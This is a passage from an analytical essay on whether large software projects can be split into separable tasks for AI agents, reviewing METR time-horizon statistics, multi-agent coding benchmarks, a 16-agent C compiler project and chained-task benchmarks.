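Or the failures may depend on each other. In the example of four repairs with an 80% success rate each, the chance of completing all four was 41% if the failures were independent. But if an agent fails only when it misunderstands the codebase, and then fails all four, its chance of completing the set is 80%. Multiplying the separate success rates would badly underestimate that chance, even though the repairs don't affect each other's code.

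Each of these explanations concerns what happens within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that METR's results can't show this, because they compare different tasks and not different moments of the same task. Ord had raised the same difficulty in a footnote. Suppose an AI system has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half. It will complete 73% of 2-hour tasks, 45% of 8-hour tasks and 42% of 10-hour tasks. It would seem that 27% of runs fail in the first two hours, but only 7% of the remaining runs fail between hours 8 and 10. The system's risk of failure never changes within any task, but the curve might suggest that it becomes more reliable as it works, because the longer tasks it completes are mostly of the easier kind.

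The poor fit of the half-life model refutes the idea that every minute of human time carries the same risk of failure regardless of the task. Adding up minutes requires that assumption. Tasks could still be chains of steps, since that weaker idea doesn't require the risk per minute to be the same across tasks.

### Two tasks of the same length

Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in how often AI succeeds at them. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

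METR now runs each task six times. On two thirds of the tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded in all six runs or failed in all six. If it had had an even chance in every run, this would have happened on only about 3% of the tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). The 50% success rate that defines its time horizon therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks. Near that horizon, GPT-5 could do some tasks and not others, and the time they take humans didn't predict which ones it could do.

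Some of this could be due to timing errors. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. A "two-hour" task might therefore take 40 minutes. But on a curve with β = 0.6, a system with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task has a 72% chance of completing a 40-minute one, and it would still succeed in six out of six attempts on only 14% of such tasks. Timing errors weaken the relationship between duration and success, but they don't look large enough to explain its weakness on their own.

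Given a hundred two-hour tasks, an agent like GPT-5 would reliably complete about a third and reliably fail about a third, rather than having an even chance at each. Retrying would therefore fix few of the failures, and if everything else in the project depends on the tasks the agent can't do, the project stops there. But a project manager could identify those tasks by having the agent try each one a few times, and then give them to a person.

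### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They started from a version of METR's curve in which all the AI systems share one value of β, because METR had found that this version predicted unseen results best.

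They then built two replacements. The simpler one uses a *spline* instead of log₂(*t*). This is a smooth curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, as long as it never turns downwards. All 26 systems share the same spline, so it shows how difficulty for AI systems in general varies with human time.

Their other model gives each task its own hidden difficulty. The spline supplies only the typical difficulty for tasks of a given length, and individual tasks or whole families of similar tasks can be harder or easier than that. The model infers a task's difficulty from which AI systems completed it. It also allows repeated runs on a task to have the same result more often than they would by chance. This was necessary because, if METR's curve were right and the runs were independent, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but they actually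 do 83% of the time.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of the groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both new models scored better than the starting version on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Most of the improvement was in predictions for the GPT-4 generation of AI systems, which had time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three models gave nearly the same curve.

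This is because the spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

This is a problem for adding up task durations. Fifteen 2-minute tasks take a person as long as one 30-minute task. A system that completes each 2-minute task 80% of the time, independently, would complete all fifteen about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). But on the flat stretch, where success barely changes with duration, the same system should complete the 30-minute task almost 80% of the time. The 30-minute task therefore can't be much like fifteen of the suite's 2-minute tasks in a row.

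Part of the reason may be the overhead in short tasks, such as reading the instructions. If the share of recorded time spent on overhead varies between tasks for reasons unrelated to the work, two tasks with very different recorded times could require about the same amount of real work. The flat stretch would then come more from how time was measured than from the software tasks themselves.

AI systems passed this range some time ago, so the flat stretch has little effect on current time horizons. The worry is about tasks longer than 30 hours. None of the 228 tasks is that long, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a straight line there. If difficulty hardly rises between week-long and month-long tasks, a small improvement in AI systems could raise the time horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply, the time horizon could stall while AI systems continue to improve.

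They test only whether human time predicts difficulty, assuming that METR's tasks represent real software work and that human time means the same thing for every task. They also don't examine the growth of the time horizon, since none of their models uses the AI systems' release dates.

### Work on which length is a poor guide

To find what besides length makes tasks hard, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features common in real work, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task. They call the total a task's *messiness*. Among tasks of equal length, AI systems did worse on the messier ones.

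Two of the hardest tasks for their length ask the worker to guess a hidden mathematical function when each test of a guess is costly. The AI systems struggled when they had no easy way to check their work. They also tended not to look for information. When given a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface, they typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the guide only after an error. These systems date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

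Messiness matters for dividing projects because it is spread unevenly over them. A task with clear instructions and its own tests is clean almost by definition. The mismatch between the stored delivery dates and the page that couldn't sort them is messier, because no ticket described it and the tests for both parts passed. If an hour of joining parts is harder for an AI system than an hour of work on one part, then even a complete list of hours, including those that belong to no task, would make the project look easier than it is.

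Kwa and colleagues also found that AI performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of their tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. But all of these tasks had automatic scorers, so even the messier half was less messy than most office work. METR later found that AI performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of relying on a scoring program.

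SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the website Upwork, is a more direct challenge. Clients had paid over a million dollars in total for these jobs, and a job's price should be a decent proxy for the hours it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and how often an AI system succeeded, and a main author of METR's original study says he still doesn't know why. Price may be a worse proxy than it seems, because clients may pay more for urgent work or when they have larger budgets. Length may also predict less about ordinary freelance jobs than about tasks that METR designed.

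Tasks that take people equally long can be much harder for AI outside software. METR found roughly similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the AI systems perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could do software tasks that take people hours, had a time horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. A software project includes some of this other work, such as looking at the finished page and noticing that a button is in the wrong place, which takes a person a few seconds.

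These comparisons probably make human time look more useful than it generally is. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the AI systems, because length then predicted success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much. When β is 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, and the 80% horizon is about 1/47 of the 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship in video understanding, among other areas, and cite another group that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

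Even within software, the effect of a task's length can be confused with the effect of its subject matter. In the blog post *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks in METR's original suite that take people 2 to 4 hours. Most of them were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had held back the model's cybersecurity skills for safety reasons. If so, the model failed because of the tasks' subject matter rather than their length. Subject matter can also lengthen a time horizon. Without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of the drop comes from a few research engineering problems about optimisation, which that model is especially good at.

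METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, AI systems had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The failure on the first task could be due to its length as well as the judgment it requires, because designing a good evaluation takes a person a long time. Length is a less likely explanation for the result on the philosophy task, because scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes or hours, and the best AI systems can now do many software tasks that take people a week.

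Large software projects require a lot of judgment of this kind. For example, Scalyr's engineers decided what their product's real advantage was. A plan might list that decision as a two-day meeting, but the value of several years' work depended on it, and no program could have scored the answer.

### Whether difficulty has a unit

Even if one could measure the difficulty of each task perfectly, it isn't clear that one could add the measurements. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is no scale of AI capability on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat. A small gain on a benchmark could be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Lewis thinks benchmarks can reasonably show that one AI system is better than another, but not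 by how much.

Adding difficulties requires more than a scale with equal steps. Temperature has equal steps, but two rooms at 20 degrees Celsius don't make one at 40, and the sum would be different in Fahrenheit. The hidden difficulties in Nguyen and Fithian's model have the same problem because their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the total difficulty of fifty tasks has no meaning on that scale. One can still say that one task is harder than another and, if the model is right, that one gap in difficulty is twice as large as another. Ord's half-life model would supply a natural unit, the risk in one minute of human time, but that model fits badly.

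Task duration is measured in minutes, so saying that a system can do tasks that take people twice as long has a clear meaning for a given set of tasks. This doesn't mean the system is twice as capable or can do twice as much of a project.

Some evidence suggests that the logarithm of human time is a reasonable scale for capability. Nguyen and Fithian's model also calculates an ability score for each AI system from all the results, without converting them back into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these scores almost exactly match the time horizons that METR published, with a correlation of over 0.99. The scores match METR's time horizons better than the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model do. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of ability with a somewhat misleading label on its vertical axis. This wouldn't satisfy Lewis, because equal differences in score represent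 equal differences in ability only if the model's formula is correct.

### Why a noisy scale can still show a trend

METR's main defence of its chart is that the trend doesn't depend on precise time horizons. The horizons range over several orders of magnitude, so an error large enough to invalidate a comparison of two similar systems hardly affects the trend's slope.

GPT-2 had a time horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours seven years later. The horizon therefore grew about 21,600 times, which is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, the doubling time was 5.1 months, and if it was 3 seconds, 6.1 months. Claude Opus 4.6's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which gives doubling times from 6.4 to 5.0 months, so an uncertainty of more than a factor of ten in that measurement changes the doubling time by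 less than six weeks.

Different systems tend to complete the same tasks (the average correlation is about 0.73), so an unlucky choice of tasks, like errors in the human times, tends to shift every system's time horizon in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any particular system's horizon.

A scale that is good enough for this purpose can still be useless for planning a project. Over the original suite, which ran from one second to 30 hours, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often AI systems succeeded. Much of this predictive power comes from the wide range of durations, just as age predicts height well among people from 1 to 20 but hardly at all among people from 30 to 40. The tickets in a project might run from an hour to a working week, a 40-fold range, compared with 100,000-fold in the suite. Near GPT-5's horizon,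 where tasks differed in length by a factor of only two, the results ranged from certain success to certain failure.

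## Experiments that divide one project among many workers

METR's statistics come from tasks that somebody had already separated from any larger project. A more direct test of separability is to divide one job among workers who know little about each other's parts and see whether the result works. Researchers have tried this with people and, much more often, with AI agents.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

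From September to November 2018, the research organisation Ought had people solve programming problems in relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and some notes to a player who hadn't seen the problem. Ought wanted to know whether people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into pieces that someone could solve without understanding the whole, which is close to asking whether the work is separable.

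*Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that the players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalls that they sometimes opened a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the entire ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug was harder, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

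The share of labour spent catching up depends heavily on the length of the turns. If each player needs 8 minutes to catch up, a 10-minute turn leaves only 2 minutes for new work, so the group uses five times as much labour as the new work requires. With one-hour turns, catching up would add only about 15%. This assumes that the notes stay the same length, but a longer project usually has more to read.

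The experiment's organiser considers it weak evidence on the larger question, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software they used. Mathematical puzzles also tend to depend on one good idea, whereas much ordinary programming consists of many small jobs in a fairly obvious order.

### A million steps without an error

AI agents can take much shorter turns. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into more than a million steps and gave each step to separate agents. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to list all the moves themselves usually succeeded with up to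 five or six disks and failed with more.

In the researchers' system, MAKER, each agent receives a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the new position. Several agents answer the same question, and the system accepts the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes. It discards answers that are very long or wrongly formatted, because these often come from faulty reasoning.

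Suppose that an agent gives the right answer with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is then

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. If agents make one error per 1,000 moves, a single agent's answers have a 37% chance of being right 1,000 times in a row and practically no chance of being right a million times. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing the puzzle to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

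Voting works well here because the pieces are small. Two agents that each had to produce 10,000 moves would hardly ever agree on all of them. By the researchers' formula, pieces of that size would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive.

Few jobs are as easy to divide as this one. The next agent can get everything it needs to know about the past from the positions of the disks, so it doesn't have to learn a "theory" of the kind Naur described. The researchers also supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that they tested agents' ability to carry out a plan, not to devise one. Even so, the errors weren't entirely independent. More steps than expected had wrong answers in both of the first two votes, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems people could divide this finely.

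### What checking can repair

Software developers run tests and try again when one fails, though they seldom vote on each line. Testing and retrying can greatly improve the odds of completing a project. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a perfect test finds every failure and the agent gets one more try, the chance that each part works rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and the chance that all ten work rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A second retry would raise the chance for all ten to 99%.

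But the second attempt has to have a fresh chance of success. GPT-5 either passed or failed all six runs on two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, so its failures there would often recur. The test also has to detect the failure, and it has to cover the ways in which the parts affect each other:

| Ten parts, each with a 90% chance of working at the first attempt | Chance that the project works |
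|---|---|
| No tests | 35% |
| Perfect tests and one retry | 90% |
| Perfect tests and one retry, but any part that fails once always fails | 35% |
| Tests that miss half of the failures, and one retry | 57% |
| Perfect tests and one retry, but each pair of parts has a 2% chance of not fitting together | 36% |

The result in the last row depends on the number of pairs. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 98% chance of fitting, the chance that they all fit is 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40%. Multiplying this by the 90% chance that every part works gives 36%, so mismatches cancel almost all the benefit of the tests. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because every part has already passed. The mismatched dates in the shop example were this kind of failure.

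Dividing the project into more parts may make each part easier, but it also creates more pairs of parts that might not fit together. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, and if each pair has the same 2% risk of not fitting, they would all fit only about 2% of the time. Good design can limit how many pairs have to fit. If only 10 of the original 45 pairs share an interface, the project in the last row works 74% of the time instead of 36%.

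### Two agents in one codebase

Several research groups have built benchmarks to test how well AI agents build parts that must fit together. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each add a different feature to the same open-source program. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 programs. Engineers wrote the features to be compatible, but adding them usually means changing some of the same code. The agents work in separate copies of the program and can message each other. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

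Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both features. In a small trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that can fail. If each agent had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent rate would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If failures came only from clashes between pairs of agents, and each pair was equally likely to clash, independently of the others, it would imply 32% and 10%. The actual rates lie between these predictions, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other, but less than the second calculation predicts.

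Letting agents message each other didn't significantly change how often they succeeded. They spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, and this reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two workers change the same lines. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code would use. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes another exchange in which one agent warned that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and the other replied that it would add the complete section.

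In the version of the study published in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three. They conclude that the overhead of splitting the work isn't the root cause of the agents' failures. This is good evidence that people can divide such tasks, but because the developers could talk to each other, it doesn't show that either could have ignored what the other was doing, as separability requires.

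Newer AI models have the same difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of requests that might come from two developers who don't know about each other. In "complementary" pairs, the code for one request has to work with the code for the other. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects it to return a dictionary. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code. Combining two separate solutions fails, but a developer who knew about both requests could satisfy them.

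| Who does the work | Success on contradictory pairs | Success on complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent, then another that starts from the first one's code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
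| Two agents at once, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% |

The researchers kept only pairs that need coordination, so these figures don't show how often ordinary tickets conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 was also tested on only 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. But six combinations of other models and agent software, tested on 155 pairs, had the same large gap. On contradictory pairs, they averaged 60% with one agent and 19% with two that were unaware of each other.

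Mediratta and colleagues also gave the agents the tests used to mark the work, so that they could correct their code until it passed. On contradictory pairs, the single agent's success rate rose to 98%, while two agents working at once, each with the tests for its own request, reached only 38%. Good tests of the parts helped, but most of the damage from dividing the work remained. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory pairs, both halves passed their own tests, but no way of merging them worked. On complementary pairs, in about half of the failures, the two halves merged without conflict but then failed because they did not match in a name, the form of a function or the shape of the data. In 92% of the single agent's failures, by contrast, it had implemented something other than what the tests required.

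The measured costs make dividing the work look better than it was because they leave out repairs. Mediratta and colleagues measured cost in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, weighted roughly by price. Two unaware agents together cost 1.17 times as much as one agent given both requests when the requests were contradictory, and 1.14 times as much when they were complementary. For the six other combinations, the averages were 1.02 and 1.05. By these figures, the costs of the parts nearly add up to the cost of the whole. But on contradictory pairs, most of the two-agent runs ended with code that didn't do both jobs, and the totals don't include the cost of repairing it.

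Working one after the other avoided most of the loss at about the same cost as working in parallel. The second agent doesn't have to predict what the first will do, because it can read the code. But it may undo the first agent's work, which happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits doubled the share of hand-offs with overwritten work, from 15% to 30% across both kinds of pair. The agents often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at the task they had been given. This complicates the reply to Newman that an agent can make up for its lack of memory by reading a complete log, because agents can misread the log.

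Messages might have worked better if the agents had read them in time. About a third of messages went unread, and fewer than a quarter reached the other agent before it began editing. The agents tended to discuss the right things, and most conversations reached a concrete agreement about names or who would edit what. When each agent also knew the other's request, they usually decided who was responsible for the disputed code. Runs with such a decision succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew.

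### When extra agents help

Other kinds of work gain a lot from division. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computing.

On a benchmark of financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 81% better than single agents. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. A team had one agent research the recipe and another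 check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

On SWE-bench Verified, the teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents. Each model attempted only 20 of its tasks, so the smallest difference amounts to less than one task per model. The single agents already completed about half of the tasks, and Kim and colleagues found that teams generally stopped being worthwhile once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Repairing an existing program is also a small job with little to divide. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and because the budget was fixed, the experiment could not test whether spending more on extra workers would finish the job sooner, which is a common reason for hiring them. Still, the results suggest that the number of agents matters less than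 whether parts of the job can be done separately.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

A much larger project succeeded because there was an unusually good way to divide its work. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the programming language C. They worked in parallel for about two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

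No agent was in charge, so at the start of each session an agent with no memory of earlier sessions read the code and notes and chose its own job. It reserved the job by writing a short text file in a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. After making its change, it merged the new code with everyone else's. The project was therefore a relay like Ought's, except that many agents worked at once and could use tests to check whether they were making progress.

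For most of the project, the agents also used the tests to divide the work. Programmers have written large collections of small C programs with known correct results for testing compilers. When hundreds of these fail for different reasons, 16 agents can each choose a different one to fix. Once the compiler passed about 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get it to compile a different open-source program, such as a database.

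The Linux kernel didn't divide this way, because it is one large program that either works or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 was no better than having one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already compiled the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which were most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those files, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Different agents could then work on different bugs in different files. GCC served the same purpose as clicking dials on Simon's safe, because agents could check some files before the new compiler could handle all of them.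 However, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further method to find them.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can divide a large project, and for most of the work they needed to know very little about what the others were doing. But much of what made the work separable came from outside the project. C has a detailed published standard, people had spent decades writing tests for it, and a finished compiler was available for comparison. Developers making a new product have nothing like these, and the $20,000 doesn't include the labour that went into creating them.

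The compiler's weaknesses are mostly in things the tests didn't measure. Test programs usually check whether an answer is right, not how long it took. Carlini acknowledged that even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with none. In one published comparison, some complicated database queries took more than 100,000 times as long when the new compiler had built the database software, although simple queries suffered far less. The project also relied on GCC for a piece of code that ordinary PCs need to start Linux. One critic complained that the agents had done only the easy parts of a compiler and copied the hard ones. The agents had no internet access, but the model's training data very probably included open-source compilers, so it is difficult to say how much of the design was new. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes often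 broke things that had worked.

### The decomposed time horizon

The compiler was one of several demonstrations that changed the mind of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt is interested in *checkable tasks*, whose results a program can easily test. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering, he tentatively estimated that the 50% time horizon for such tasks that don't need many new ideas was between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. This was about 20 times the time horizon for tasks like METR's.

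Greenblatt thinks that AI systems do so well on these tasks because they can write tests and then keep improving the program against them. An agent that makes a poor decision loses some time but can recover, much as retries rescued the ten-part project. He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. After spending one or two hours writing instructions, and with occasional reminders to keep going or tidy up, he got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program rivalled a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low. On a difficult AI research task, similar agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue.

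One commenter questioned how to interpret the long horizons, arguing that an AI system that can use a great deal of computing is better compared with a large supply of people who each work on the project for only *T* hours. The project's *decomposed time horizon* is the shortest *T* that would still let them finish. A project that takes one person several years might have a decomposed time horizon of a few days.

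Copying an existing program that comes with tests is a good example. A newcomer can choose a failing test, use the original program to see what should happen, write the missing code and run the other tests to check that nothing else has broken. They could probably do this in a few days without learning much about the rest of the project, and the next person could do the same with another test. The commenter expected many newcomers working this way to make a huge number of mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and to leave code that was hard to maintain. They saw roughly the same faults in what AI systems were producing. On this view, the AI systems had shown that they could do a few days' or a week's work many times over, but not that they could do a year's work.

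Greenblatt broadly agreed, but said he hadn't assumed an unlimited budget and had in mind AI systems that cost between 1% and 100% as much as the human labour they replace. He therefore suggested a stricter definition. An AI system has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team of people who each work for a week before someone replaces them, and who together use no more than about 100 times the project's normal labour.

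That limit is still generous. A project that normally takes one person a year, or about 2,000 hours, could use 200,000 hours, enough for 5,000 people to work 40 hours each. On average, each would have to do only 24 minutes' worth of the original work and could spend the rest of the week reading, testing and correcting other people's mistakes. Relay players who spend 8 of their 10 minutes catching up use only five times the normal labour. But if newcomers need more than a week to learn enough to make any useful change, none of the 5,000 will make one. The decomposed time horizon therefore depends less on the size of a project than on how long a newcomer needs to understand one piece of it, change it and check the change. If Naur is right that newcomers can't learn some programs from documents, short stints would fail on those programs however many people took part.

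The definition also limits labour but not calendar time. If the 5,000 people had to work one after another, they would take about 96 years. A project can therefore have a short decomposed time horizon and still be impractically slow to complete this way, unless many workers can work at once or each works much faster than a person, as AI agents often can.

METR's rule against counting 1,000 separate mathematics problems as one long task excludes only the simplest cases of work that can be divided among many workers. A C compiler can't be trivially split into independent tasks, because every change goes into the same program, so it would count as a single very long task under METR's rule. Yet a series of agents with no memory of each other wrote one, so its decomposed time horizon might be quite short.

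Greenblatt's own trials fit the commenter's explanation fairly well. Similar agents made months of progress on software that they could test and improve piece by piece, but only days of progress on research that they couldn't. The trials don't prove the explanation, because the research also required better ideas and judgment, and an agent without those might have failed even on a short research task. Greenblatt also expects AI systems to become unusually good at divided work, since they read quickly and can leave notes for other copies of themselves. An AI system might then succeed with stints too short for people, in which case the human team would be a poor guide to the system's abilities.

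A direct test would be to give people the compiler project with the same tests, replace each person after a week, and see how far they got. Ought's relay is the closest experiment to this, but its players solved puzzles in ten-minute turns.

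## Tests in which each task inherits the code of the last

Developers who take over a project inherit its code as well as its notes, and most benchmarks don't measure how that inheritance affects their work. SWE-bench and METR's suite both give an AI system the same prepared starting point for a task, whatever it did on earlier tasks. In the shop example, anyone timed on the page of past orders would start from code in which a competent developer had already stored the delivery dates in a sortable form.

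Long tasks avoid part of this problem, because an agent that does a week's work in a single task has to build on its own earlier code. But the agent usually knows all the requirements from the start, while people who develop a product often learn of new requirements only after they have built the earlier ones. In 2026, several research groups built benchmarks in which the requirements arrive one at a time and the code carries over.

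### Programs that grow step by step

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with 3 to 8 steps each, 196 steps in total. The agent begins each problem with an empty folder. It starts each later step with its earlier code but no memory of writing it, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. In the next four steps, it adds support for two more programming languages, patterns that match the structure of code, automatic corrections, and another three languages, in that order. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through the program at the first step will have a lot to rewrite at the second and the fifth.

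None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, met all the new requirements at 28.1% of the steps, but everything from earlier steps also worked at only 14.8%. Nearly half of its successes on new requirements therefore came with a failure in something older. Averaged over the models, results got worse as the problems went on:

| Measure | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
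| Passed the core tests of the new requirements | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Passed all tests of the new requirements | about 26% | about 7% |
| Functions with at least 10 separate routes through them | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Routes through the most complicated function | 27.5 | 69.0 |
| Cost of the step, compared with the first | × 1 | × 2.2 |

Duplication in the code also grew by 96%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps. The model had repeated the same pair of instructions for each of seven options instead of writing one shared function.

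The study provides little evidence that the agents failed because they had made a mess of the code. Orlanski and colleagues define a program's *erosion* as the share of its complexity that sits in functions with more than ten routes through them. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next step's tests (−0.02). Length was a better predictor (−0.21), and it also predicted the cost of the next step much better than erosion did (0.50 compared with 0.17). Length is not necessarily a sign of messy code, because any programmer would need a longer program to meet five sets of requirements than to meet one.

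### Harder steps and worse foundations

Later tasks in a chain can have lower success rates even if it doesn't matter how the earlier ones were solved. The later requirements may be harder, and a larger program takes longer to read and has more that can break. Neither violates measurement independence, because a benchmark designer could capture both effects by measuring the fifth task alone, starting from good code that already meets the first four requirements. Measurement independence fails if success at the fifth task depends on how someone solved the second, because the fifth task then has no single difficulty to measure.

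To tell these apart, researchers have to run the same later task from different versions of the earlier work. SlopCodeBench has only the agent's own version. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 repairs from 54 Python projects into chains and found that performance fell by up to 70% as the chains got longer, but it too followed each agent along a single path. Larger tasks can produce a similar drop without any inheritance. The tasks in *SWE-EVO* (2025) are the size of a software release, change 21 files on average, and start from the developers' code rather than the agent's. GPT-5 completed 21% of them, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026).

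*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups past changes to seven open-source projects into 98 "milestones", each a coherent piece of development that changes about 27 files on average. In one version of the test, the agent starts every milestone from the developers' code. In the other, it works through a project's 9 to 23 milestones in order, building on its own code. Leading models scored over 80% in the first version and at most 38% in the second. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%.

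The tasks were the same, so the drop can't come from harder requirements. But the score overstates how much worse agents became at new work, because it is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of new tests that the agent passes and a measure of how little it breaks. A typical milestone has 17 tests of new behaviour and 6,218 of old behaviour. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests, but one bug makes 100 old tests fail. The second number is then 18/118, or 15% (the formula adds 1 to the top and bottom), and the score is 26%. If nobody fixes the bug, it can lower the score again at each later milestone.

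This kind of breakage accounts for much of the drop. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady rate while failures in older features accumulated. *SWE-CI* (2026), which tested 20 models on evolving code, also found that the models had particular trouble avoiding such failures.

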